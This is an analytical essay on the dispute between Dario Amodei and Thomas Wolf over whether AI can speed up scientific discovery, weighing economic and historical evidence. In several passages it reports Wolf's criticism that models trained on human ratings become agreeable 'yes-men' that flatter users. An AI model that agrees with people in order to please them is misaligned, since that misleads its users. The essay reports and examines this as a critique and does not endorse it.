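# The dispute between Dario Amodei and Thomas Wolf over whether AI can make scientific breakthroughs

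## The two essays and what each one claims

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the good that advanced AI could do. He forecast that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Thomas Wolf, co-founder and chief science officer of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, responded in March 2025 with a shorter essay. He doubted that the AI systems of the time were on track to produce such rapid progress. The two disagree about whether AI will make major scientific discoveries itself or only help people make them.

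Each has a commercial interest in his answer. Anthropic trains large models and sells access to them, so Amodei gains if customers and investors expect a lot from the next ones. Wolf explained in Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, a podcast interview from about August 2025, that Hugging Face gains when many people train and share models through its site. He therefore has less to lose if the biggest models from a few laboratories disappoint. Both also draw on their own research experience in their arguments, Amodei's in biology and neuroscience and Wolf's in the physics of superconducting materials.

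### Models, training and benchmarks

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models ("models" from here on). A model is a computer program that takes in text and uses billions of adjustable numbers to produce more text. Developers build a model in two broad stages.

In the first stage, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Over trillions of words, the model picks up grammar, facts and much of the reasoning in the texts, because all of these help it predict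 the next word.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check can be as simple as whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. When people score answers, they reward what they like, usually helpfulness and politeness, and sometimes mere agreement.

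Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The people who write a benchmark usually know the correct answers in advance, because the models' answers have to be marked, and Wolf emphasizes this.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoids the common term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and full of hype, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He has in mind a model, probably similar in form to today's though perhaps with a different design or training, that meets six conditions:

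1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has yet proved and write very good novels.
2. It can use whatever a person working at a computer uses: text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet. Through these it can order materials, instruct people and direct experiments, with more skill than the most capable humans.
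3. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it must wait for the physical world or for slow software.
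6. The copies can do unrelated jobs or work together as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In a footnote to the first condition, Amodei defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems across many domains, and he counts creativity as part of it, along with reasoning, learning and planning. A system that answered every exam question but never had an idea of its own would therefore not be powerful AI in his sense, however many copies of it ran. This is easy to miss because the main text's examples (theorems, difficult code) are largely tasks that somebody else has set. Amodei also concedes that some researchers regard intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, but he leaves that debate for another time. Wolf's objection more or less takes up that debate, since he thinks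 the ability to answer questions is separate from the ability to ask them, in both people and models.

In the essay, Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon, and asks only what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after that. He writes that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make the important discoveries in biology and medicine come at least ten times as fast, since a few gifted people make most of them. He doesn't think it would transform the world in days, because experiments and building hardware take time, but he finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He calls this faster progress the "compressed 21st century". It might bring prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths,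 prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he had no rigorous method for drawing up this list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong. He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and expects cures for most mental illness. The rest of the essay, on poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning, is more about society than discovery.

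### Wolf's essay

In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf recalls that Amodei's essay amazed him on first reading, but when he reread it a few days later, he felt that much of it was wishful thinking. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead "if we just continue on current trends".

Wolf starts with his own career. He came from a small village, got top marks throughout his time at a leading French engineering school, and won a place at MIT for a doctorate. (VentureBeat reported that he attended MIT; according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Thom Wolf*, he completed his doctorate at Sorbonne University and ESPCI.) Exams were easy for him because he could see where the examiners were heading, but when he began research he found he was mediocre at it. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations on known theories, and he found it very hard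 to question what his teachers had taught him. He suspects he was no Einstein partly because he was good at school.

He concludes from this that people are wrong to picture Newton or Einstein as good students with more of the same talent. He mentions that a teacher called Edison "addled", that Barbara McClintock was criticized for her odd way of thinking before she won a Nobel Prize, and that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for ETH Zurich. One man's memory and three anecdotes cannot establish how discovery works in general, and there are also counterexamples, such as Marie Curie, who came first in her physics degree.

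Wolf's main argument is that science advances when somebody asks a new question or doubts what everyone has learned. Copernicus proposed that the earth orbits the sun against all the learning of his time or, as Wolf puts it in machine-learning terms, "despite all his training dataset". Einstein began special relativity from the assumption that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which contradicted common sense. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but some 25 years passed before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf estimates that one or two such breakthroughs happen each year, and he agrees with Amodei that they account for most of a century's progress. Amodei also cites the 25-year delay with CRISPR, but he takes it as a sign that smarter scientists would have had the idea sooner.

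Wolf next discusses two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which consist of very hard questions with definite answers that the setters already know. He used to do very well on this kind of exam. He thinks such tests are one reason why models, despite having practically all human knowledge in memory, had by early 2025 produced no new knowledge by connecting facts that nobody had connected before. He says they were instead doing "manifold filling", which means filling in the gaps between things people already know. In his view, developers were building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries", though he grants that this suits a field whose main aim is to make good assistants. He would prefer to test whether a model can challenge its own training data or ask a question that opens a new line of research, perhaps using recent discoveries that the model has not seen.

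In a postscript, Wolf discusses a likely counterexample: Move 37, the startling move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. He considers it still a top student's answer to a question within the rules of Go, and says the Einstein-level feat would have been inventing Go. He adds that models will probably soon find a mathematical proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and that this will not count either. Although a defender of Amodei might complain that almost nothing could meet this very high standard, Wolf set it in advance and named at least one thing in mathematics that would meet it: a connection between unrelated fields that founds a new area of research.

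Wolf writes that models will not bring scientific revolutions "yet", because developers must first find a way to reward them for questioning what they have learned. On the day the essay came out, VentureBeat reported that he thought today's systems were "fundamentally incapable" of such revolutions, which is a stronger claim than any he made. The two essays do not strictly contradict each other, since Amodei allows that powerful AI may need different training. He could be right about what a creative system would achieve even if Wolf is right that the training of early 2025 would not produce one.

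### What Wolf's summary of Amodei leaves out

Wolf says Amodei predicts a "country of Einsteins" that will exist within a year or two and will make all the discoveries of the 21st century in 5 to 10 years. This summary is imprecise in a way that affects the argument.

Amodei wrote "geniuses", not "Einsteins". Einstein's name suggests someone who overturns the foundations of a field, whereas most of the discoveries Amodei lists are techniques, such as new kinds of microscope or genome sequencing. He also limited his forecast of compressed progress to biology and medicine, then extended it to neuroscience but not to physics. He gives particle physics as a field where more intelligence might not help much, because physicists already have plenty of theories and lack the data to choose between them. So when Wolf brings up special relativity, he is disputing a claim Amodei never made. Wolf's CRISPR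 example does fall within biology, and it is his strongest argument against Amodei's actual forecast.

The last difference is about time. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI exists. "A year or two" is a fair reading of his remark that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but he gave that date as the early end of a wide range, and his forecast doesn't depend on it. If powerful AI came in 2040, the forecast could not be tested until then.

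### What they have said since

Wolf repeated his case several times during 2025, with changing emphasis. In May, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that he had made a more practical complaint, that benchmarks were becoming saturated and so it was getting harder to tell which model was best. By June he had returned to the subject of questions. "In science, asking the question is the hard part, it's not finding the answer," he told Nolan (2025) in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, adding that the answer is often quite obvious once someone has asked the question. That goes further than his essay, and it looks wrong for medicine, where people have long asked what causes Alzheimer's disease and the answer is still not obvious.

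Later that month, at a conference in London, he applied the argument to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes and won its creators a Nobel Prize. According to Newcomer's *Novelty and Discovery* (2025), he granted that such systems explore the possibilities but denied that they invent "a new way to play".

He was most conciliatory in a podcast interview with Sequoia Capital that summer. He said that once a human researcher has decided what is worth studying, models can multiply the number of predictions the researcher can make by ten, a hundred or a thousand. He wanted models with stronger opinions and some taste, and he thought they lacked both because they always agree with the user. He expected the solution to build on the same technology, perhaps with different training. His criticism was therefore aimed more at how developers currently train language models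 than at the models' underlying potential.

Wolf gave two reasons for his doubts in an October 2025 interview, reported in Newsio's *Why current AI models won’t make scientific breakthroughs*. The first was that chatbots tend to agree with their users. The second was that the underlying models are designed to predict the most likely next word, while a scientist looks for something "surprisingly unlikely" but true. He expected models to serve as a "co-pilot for a scientist".

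The second reason is weaker than it sounds. It describes only the first stage of training, and after reinforcement learning the scores also shape the output. What is likely also depends on what came before, so after a page of careful evidence for a strange conclusion, that conclusion may well be the most likely continuation. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the scoring also favours accepted opinion. Wolf's first reason supplies something like this premise when people give the scores, but when an automatic check gives them, it is much less clear why an unorthodox answer that passes should score worse than an orthodox one.

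Wolf does not appear to have restated his argument in 2026. His onstage conversation with an OpenAI manager in July, *Laura Modiano (OpenAI) & Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face) Fireside* (2026), was about robots. There are hints that he has not changed his mind. AI Engineer's 2026 speaker profile still lists among his ideas that AI for science must generate unexpected questions and challenge established assumptions. *¿Quién es Thomas Wolf?*, a July profile from the Mexican outlet SDP Noticias, says without citing a source that he is now interested in AI that can take part in producing genuinely new scientific knowledge. And traeai, a website that compiles machine-written summaries of his posts on X, records his enthusiasm for Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark that tests whether a model can carry out real scientific workflows from the command line. If that summary is accurate, he was welcoming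 a better test of AI as a research assistant, which falls short of the test of originality he called for in his essay.

It is unclear whether Amodei has ever answered Wolf by name. VentureBeat, Nolan and Newsio all contrast the two men's views, but none quotes a reply. Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses" again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay he published in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay treats such a country as a possible threat to national security that could materialise within one to two years.

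## Amodei's argument for a tenfold rise in the rate of discovery

Amodei doesn't set his argument out formally, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Biology gets roughly one major discovery a year, and together these discoveries drive more than half of its progress.
2. With many more talented and creative researchers, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often.
3. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different groups can pursue them at the same time.
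4. Nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them.
5. Powerful AI would supply the missing researchers.

If all five hold, his forecast of a compressed 21st century follows. The fifth is true by definition, since Amodei counts creativity as part of what makes an AI powerful. That doesn't show that anyone can build such an AI, and he has a little doubt about it. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he was almost certain AI would learn to do tasks whose results are hard to check, but that any fundamental uncertainty he had left was about those tasks. One of his examples was making a discovery like CRISPR, the kind of discovery the tenfold claim is about.

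Amodei hedges the first premise with "perhaps" and "arguably" and gives no count to support it. He does quote the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that science depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, in that order. Wolf doesn't dispute the premise.

The forecast also depends on the fourth premise. If major discoveries came ten times as fast but the rest of biology kept its old pace, overall progress would speed up only five- or sixfold. Progress that builds on a discovery can be slow. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello described RNA interference, a way of silencing chosen genes, in 1998, and the first drug based on it reached the American market in 2018. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of getting RNA into the right cells. Amodei could fairly answer that cleverer chemists would have solved that problem sooner, too.

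### Returns to intelligence and the five things that limit them

Economists call what one more unit of something adds, when everything else stays the same, its "marginal returns." Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring another pilot achieves very little. He wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. For example, a smarter chemist may choose a better reaction to try, but still has to wait just as long for the flask to heat.

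He names five things that can hold intelligence back:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Growing cells can take days or weeks, an animal experiment months, and a study of people years or even decades.
- *Data.* Biologists have plenty of data, but little of it isolates the effect they care about from thousands of others. Amodei used to measure the proteins in biological samples, and his results didn't show which cells the proteins came from, or which part of the cell.
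- *Complexity.* In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately buys only about ten more days of useful forecast.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, ethics, habits and bureaucracy all slow things down, and an AI that respects them cannot simply skip a clinical trial.
- *Physical law.* Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

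Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around every limit except physical law, for example by replacing experiments on live animals with experiments on cells, building better instruments, or helping to reform the trial system. These limits would therefore slow powerful AI badly at first and less over time, and the forecast depends on how quickly they ease.

Many biologists are sceptical because they think of AI as a way to analyse data, and analysis cannot make up for bad data. Amodei calls this the most common misunderstanding of his view. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that could get better data by deciding which experiments to run and having robots or people run them, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

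The same framework explains why he accepts a century of progress in ten years but is very sceptical about a century in one. A project that needs four six-month rounds of mouse experiments will take two years however clever its leaders are, unless they can design the experiments so well that they need fewer rounds (which Amodei thinks AI may help with). But a thousand such projects could run during the same two years, so he is open even to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he admits may sound absurd. He gives no estimate of how many laboratories, technicians and mice this parallel work would take.

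The argument also depends heavily on the third premise, for which Amodei's main evidence is his general experience as a biologist. Even if most discoveries are independent, a few long chains of dependent ones could limit the overall rate of progress. For instance, biologists found CRISPR by reading DNA sequences, so they needed sequencing first. If the century's progress includes one chain of twenty discoveries that each take two years of experiments, that chain takes forty years, no matter how many other discoveries are made in the meantime.

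Clinical trials look like the hardest limit to overcome, and Amodei has a good answer to part of the problem. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. This is statistically sound. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many patients. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. If each drug took about a year to test and only a few tries were needed, trials would fit within his forecast.

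COVID was a favourable case, though, because so many people were catching it that the trials had enough infections to count within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might need few patients if the drug worked very well, but researchers would still have to wait for the untreated group to fall ill. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty for anti-ageing drugs, and hopes that better experiments on animals and cells, or even simulations, will shorten the wait.

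### Skill, luck and the people who keep succeeding

The second premise is the most important part of the argument. Amodei's first reason for it is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each. He takes this as a sign that discovery depends on skill. If discovery were mostly random search, long experiments might limit its pace instead.

Optogenetics, one of his own examples, fits this very well. The technique controls nerve cells with light, and five people wrote the 2005 paper that demonstrated it in neurons. Three of them went on to lead work on other major tools. Karl Deisseroth's group developed CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Edward Boyden's developed expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail. Feng Zhang's group was among the first to edit human cells with CRISPR. It is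 hard to attribute this to chance, but talent may not be the only explanation, because the three had also worked together at Stanford.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, examined the publications of 2,887 physicists across their careers, along with data on scientists in other fields. Scientists tend to publish most when they are young. After allowing for this, they found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last.

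They then built a model to separate ability, productivity and luck. It treats a paper's impact, measured by citations, as the product of two numbers. One is luck, which is drawn anew for each paper from a distribution that is the same for every scientist. The other, which they call Q, varies between scientists but stays constant throughout a career. With the same luck, a scientist with twice the Q gets twice the citations. Writing more papers gives a scientist more draws.

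So Amodei is right that some people are persistently better at producing influential work. But Q isn't a measure of intelligence, because it could also reflect a famous laboratory, well-connected co-authors or a fashionable field. The sociologist Robert Merton showed that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Still, if Q mostly reflected reputation, it should rise as a scientist becomes better known, and in the model it doesn't. This suggests that at least some of it is personal.

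Amodei wrongly treats skill and random search as alternatives. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues propose, the two multiply, and even a scientist with a very high Q needs many attempts to be fairly sure of a great success. This weakens Amodei's forecast only a little in a field like mathematics, where an AI could make another attempt with some more computing, but it matters more in biology, where another attempt usually requires another experiment.

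### Discoveries that could have come sooner

His second reason is that scientists often could have made these discoveries years earlier. If the necessary facts were already available and nobody had put them together, smarter people would have made the discoveries sooner.

Several people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that one more genius would not have brought those discoveries forward by much. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because the rivals gave up when they saw the result in print. When several people reach the same idea within a year or two, an instrument or an earlier result has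 probably just made it possible.

Part of this pattern may come from how historians collect their cases. They easily notice when two people publish the same idea, but an idea that was available for decades before anyone had it is much harder to notice. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists independently reported them in 1900. Without Mendel's paper, the laws might look like an idea that became available only around 1900.

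Mendel made his discovery, but other scientists failed to take it up. Amodei's own example of mRNA vaccines is similar, because he says a lack of support from the scientific community delayed the work for years. A smarter inventor would not have helped much there, though smarter readers and funders might have. Millions of AI copies could at least read everything that anyone publishes, but somebody would still have to pay for the experiments.

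Amodei's main example is CRISPR, which took about 25 years to go from discovery to use in gene editing. Biologists spent much of that time finding out what it does in bacteria, and then two groups independently showed, within months of each other, how to program it to cut DNA. Cleverer biologists might well have got there sooner, but thinking harder could not have saved all 25 years, because some of that time went on experiments.

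Merton still thought genius mattered. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, shared with a total of some 30 other scientists. He thought of a genius as someone who does alone what it would otherwise take many people to do. This partly supports Amodei's argument. A country of scientists like Kelvin would make an enormous number of discoveries, but many of these would have only just become possible, and the scientists would then have to wait for the next instrument or result.

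### Scrappy projects and survivorship

Amodei's third reason is that major discoveries often come from projects that were cheap or were afterthoughts nobody considered promising. He infers that ingenuity matters more than money.

This is the weakest of the three, because people remember the scrappy projects that succeeded and forget the rest. If 10,000 small projects each had a 0.2% chance of a major discovery, and 10 huge ones each had a 20% chance, the small projects would produce 20 discoveries on average and the huge ones 2. Small projects would then account for an average of ten in every eleven discoveries, even though each huge project was a hundred times more likely to succeed. Judging whether ingenuity or money matters more requires counting the failures too, and comparing what each kind of project cost.

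Other major advances required large resources as well as ingenuity. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and cost nearly 3 billion dollars. AlphaFold, which Amodei offers as proof that AI can solve important biological problems, was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. The cheap successes show that some major discoveries need little money, but they don't show that only cleverness was missing where nothing was discovered.

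Together, the three grounds make it likely that better scientists would discover more. None of them is a reason to expect a tenfold increase in particular, and Amodei calls that number a guess.

### Critics who think geniuses would have to wait

Several critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI will become very capable, but doubt that science or the economy would speed up so much. The best known is the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Amodei mentions as a careful thinker who has raised this concern. Cowen linked to the essay on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), and quoted the passage about pilots and planes. He took the same idea further in a remark to *The Economist*, which he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, saying that "the stronger the AI is, the more the weaknesses of the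 other factors bind".

Cowen (2025) also argues, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, that when some industries become more productive, the less productive ones tend to grow as a share of the economy, an effect economists call cost disease. Much of the American economy now consists of slow sectors that the government runs or subsidizes, and he doubts they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. These sectors arguably include universities, hospitals and regulators, and medical research depends on all three.

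In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman makes the point at the level of a single laboratory by listing what delays researchers: repeating failed experiments, waiting for instruments, ethics approval for work on people and animals, legal agreements over data, hiring, visas, and peer review. A country of geniuses would avoid some of these delays. Copies of a model don't need visas or years of training, and better planning should mean fewer failed experiments. But ethics committees wouldn't meet more often, and if AI sent them ten times as many proposals, the queue could get longer.

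In the interview with Patel, Amodei said that he expected the change to be "extremely fast, but not instant". In his essay he had been fairly unconcerned about the adoption of new drugs, because drugs generally get used once they exist. In 2026 he gave more weight to obstacles in manufacturing, regulation and distribution, and cited polio, which health workers have still not eradicated despite decades of vaccination. He also said that the economy might grow by 10 to 20% a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Amodei's company, Anthropic, expects 3 to 5%, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, because the physical world resists digital change.

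Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers at the institute Epoch AI, dispute the importance of research itself. Their article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* names Amodei's essay as one it argues against. American labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly 20%. They attribute about half of the growth to more machinery and buildings per worker, and much of the rest to better management and learning on the job. They conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

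This argument doesn't undermine Amodei's forecast about medicine, because a cure for Alzheimer's disease would greatly benefit people even if it hardly affected productivity. Erdil and Barnett also think that fully automated research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But two of their other arguments are relevant to the tenfold claim.

The first is about what scientists do. They took a standard list of a medical scientist's 14 tasks and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of them, and for just one of the five most important. The other tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. Amodei could answer that powerful AI, as he defines it, could plan the studies and direct people or robots to do the rest, but then those people and robots would become the scarce resource.

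The second concerns how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1 or more, unlimited thinking can raise output without limit even when the number of experiments stays fixed. Below 1, output has a ceiling. In the standard formula, with equal weight on thinking and experiments, it can rise at most by a factor of 2^(s/(1−s)), where s is the elasticity. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure held for thinking and experiments in biology, unlimited thinking would speed up discovery only about fivefold. A tenfold increase would need an elasticity of at least 0.77.

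Nobody knows the right elasticity for biology, and the ceiling depends heavily on it, rising from 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 512 at 0.9. Amodei would also reject the assumption that the number of experiments stays fixed, since he expects AI to build instruments and run laboratories. *The engineer as magus*, an essay from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes him as confident that AI can get around such bottlenecks and points to work by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang for reasons to worry that it cannot.

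Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the other critics. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they write that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress stayed constant or even slowed by the measures they review. One study they cite found that the number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed even though far more people were publishing. Another found that 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. They admit that every such measure has flaws, but most give similar results.

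This is probably the best evidence against the second premise, because the number of researchers has already grown hugely without a matching rise in breakthroughs. Amodei could answer that most of the added researchers were average, while he wants exceptional ones. But the number of exceptional researchers has presumably risen too, as more countries have built universities and more people have been able to attend them.

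Narayanan and Kapoor think scientific progress slowed partly because there are too many papers to read, so scientists stick to the famous ones and new ideas get lost. Another cause, in their view, is that universities reward people for publishing a lot, which discourages risky work. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They also worry that AI will spread errors and help scientists make good predictions from bad theories, as astronomers once did by adding more and more circles to an earth-centred model of the planets.

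A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that their essay is about AI much like that of July 2025, while the AI leaders they criticize mean something very different. The objection is fair, at least for the argument about attention, since powerful AI could read every paper. The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, because if universities and journals keep rewarding quantity, they could easily use better AI to produce more of what they already reward.

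### The complaint that Amodei is too cautious

Some readers have instead criticized the essay as too cautious. Amodei describes AI that becomes somewhat smarter than the best humans, then looks 5 to 10 years ahead as if it would stay at roughly that level. But a million virtual geniuses could work on improving AI itself. If their successors were far more intelligent, they might build better robots, generate much more energy and simulate experiments that people now have to perform, and discovery could then speed up by much more than tenfold.

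In a footnote, Amodei says he thinks powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish and other factors become the limit. In another footnote he tells anyone who finds his forecast tame to "touch grass", and adds that his pace is probably close to what society could absorb without extreme turbulence. The risk of turbulence may be a good reason not to want faster progress, but it isn't evidence that faster progress won't happen.

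The first footnote has more substance, and Erdil and Barnett agree with Amodei here, at least about AI research. On a fixed stock of computer chips, AI systems doing research could look for better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more of these systems, and so on. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this loop would be about as likely as not to keep accelerating if research effort were the only thing needed. But Erdil and Barnett think that AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power, so a lack of chips would probably stop the loop early. Arvind Narayanan has suggested another limit, which he discusses with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He says that for uses such as self-driving cars, developers have to try a system in the real world and wait for it to fail before it can learn from its failures.

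But a footnote is a brief treatment of such a large question. Amodei writes in the main text that intelligence gets around most limits in the long run, and greater intelligence should presumably do so sooner. If he is right that AI could replace slow animal experiments with fast ones on cells, a much smarter AI might do so within a year or two, which would weaken his reasons for ruling out a hundred years of progress in one year. If the critics are right that the animal experiments can't be replaced, those reasons also count against the tenfold rise.

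## What counts as a scientific breakthrough

Amodei and Wolf agree that one or two discoveries a year account for most progress, though Amodei is counting only in biology and Wolf apparently in all of science. Wolf calls the rest "mostly noise". Amodei identifies these discoveries by what they lead to, such as new experiments and treatments, while Wolf looks at how somebody arrived at them, and specifically for a person who doubted what everyone else believed.

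A discovery can pass one test and fail the other. Cheap genome sequencing changed biology enormously without contradicting any textbook. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, he contradicted nearly every geologist, but his theory had little effect on geology until measurements of the ocean floor revived it half a century later.

### Amodei's list of techniques

Six of the seven entries on Amodei's list of major discoveries are techniques. CRISPR, microscopy, genome sequencing and optogenetics are tools for observing or changing living things. Messenger RNA vaccines and cell therapies, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a disease, are general methods of treatment. The last entry covers "conceptual insights" such as the germ theory of disease and the link between the immune system and cancer. In a footnote, Amodei thanks Parag Mallick for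 suggesting this point.

Amodei thinks tools matter so much because biology is complicated and its data are poor, and a good tool gets around both problems. In support, he quotes Sydney Brenner's remark that science advances through "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order".

In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced this remark to his notes for a talk in Basel in March 1980. The notes describe the "interplay" of techniques, discoveries and ideas and list them in order of "decreasing importance", but the report of the talk in *Nature* left out both phrases. So Amodei is right that Brenner ranked techniques first, though Brenner also thought that techniques and ideas worked together. In the same talk, Brenner regretted that many young biologists felt resources and logistics mattered more than ingenuity in parts of their subject. Amodei draws nearly the opposite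 lesson from the history of techniques.

In another footnote, Amodei lists discoveries that AI might make, including more selective gene editing, better cell therapies, better implanted devices, control over stem cells and the immune system, and more software like AlphaFold, all of which biologists already want.

### Wolf's examples and Kuhn's revolutions

Wolf's main examples, Copernicus's model of the solar system and special relativity, are theories, and he calls such breakthroughs paradigm shifts. The term comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles with a shared paradigm, which is a set of assumptions, methods and model solutions learned as students. They might measure a constant more exactly or extend a theory to a new case. They expect every puzzle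 to have a solution within the paradigm, so when an experiment goes wrong they usually blame themselves or the equipment. Sometimes failures accumulate until scientists in the field lose confidence in the paradigm and some start work on a rival. If the rival wins, the field has had a revolution, and scientists then ask different questions and accept different things as answers.

Normal science sounds like the work of Wolf's good student, and a revolution sounds like what he wants from AI. But Kuhn thought it takes detailed, orthodox work to expose the failures that lead to a revolution, because only someone who knows exactly what to expect will notice when it doesn't happen. Astronomers noticed a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's general relativity later explained, only because generations of them had applied Newton's theory so carefully. Many obedient students might therefore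 bring a revolution closer, even if they couldn't carry one out.

Revolutions of this size are also much rarer than one or two a year. The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about seven in the past 500 years that came from new concepts and about twenty from new tools. Kuhn allowed for small revolutions that concern only a couple of dozen specialists, but those seldom win Nobel Prizes, and Wolf says the paradigm shifts he means usually do. Einstein won his prize mainly for the law of the photoelectric effect, not for relativity. Nobel Prizes have also gone to discoveries of the kind on Amodei's list, including copying DNA by PCR, cryo-electron microscopy, CRISPR and the work behind mRNA vaccines.

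Wolf seems to use "paradigm shift" in two senses. When he agrees with Amodei that paradigm shifts drive most progress, he must mean something broad enough to happen every year. When he argues that obedient models won't produce any, he has Copernicus and Einstein in mind. An obedient model may well be unable to make discoveries like theirs, but it doesn't follow that it couldn't make most of a century's progress. To support that conclusion, Wolf would have to show that the ordinary breakthroughs that happen every year also require somebody to defy the textbooks.

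### Four grades of novelty

One way to check this is to sort discoveries by how much of the problem was already there when the discoverer arrived:

1. *A new answer to a set question.* Others have already asked the question and roughly agree on what would count as an answer. AlphaFold is an example, since biologists had been trying to predict the shapes of proteins for decades and had held a regular contest in it since 1994.
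2. *A new connection between known facts.* Each fact is in print, but nobody has put them together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support.
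3. *A new question.* Somebody asks what others had not thought of asking, or had not thought worth asking. In the 1870s Georg Cantor asked whether some infinite collections are larger than others, and the answer founded a branch of mathematics.
4. *The rejection of an accepted assumption.* In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, at a time when doctors blamed stress and acid and thought that bacteria could not live in the stomach.

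These grades rank discoveries by originality, not importance. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be a new answer to a set question, but it would matter more than most new questions. A single discovery can also combine several grades.

Amodei's list consists mostly of new answers and new connections. Optogenetics is typical. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that neuroscientists needed a way to control one type of nerve cell without affecting the others, and he later suggested using light. The researchers who managed it used a light-sensitive protein from green algae, which other biologists had been studying for different reasons. Germ theory is the clearest exception, because it contradicted the belief of many doctors at the time that bad air caused disease. Amodei expects more new answers and connections, as he believes that scientists who were smarter and better at connecting what biologists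 already know could make hundreds of major discoveries.

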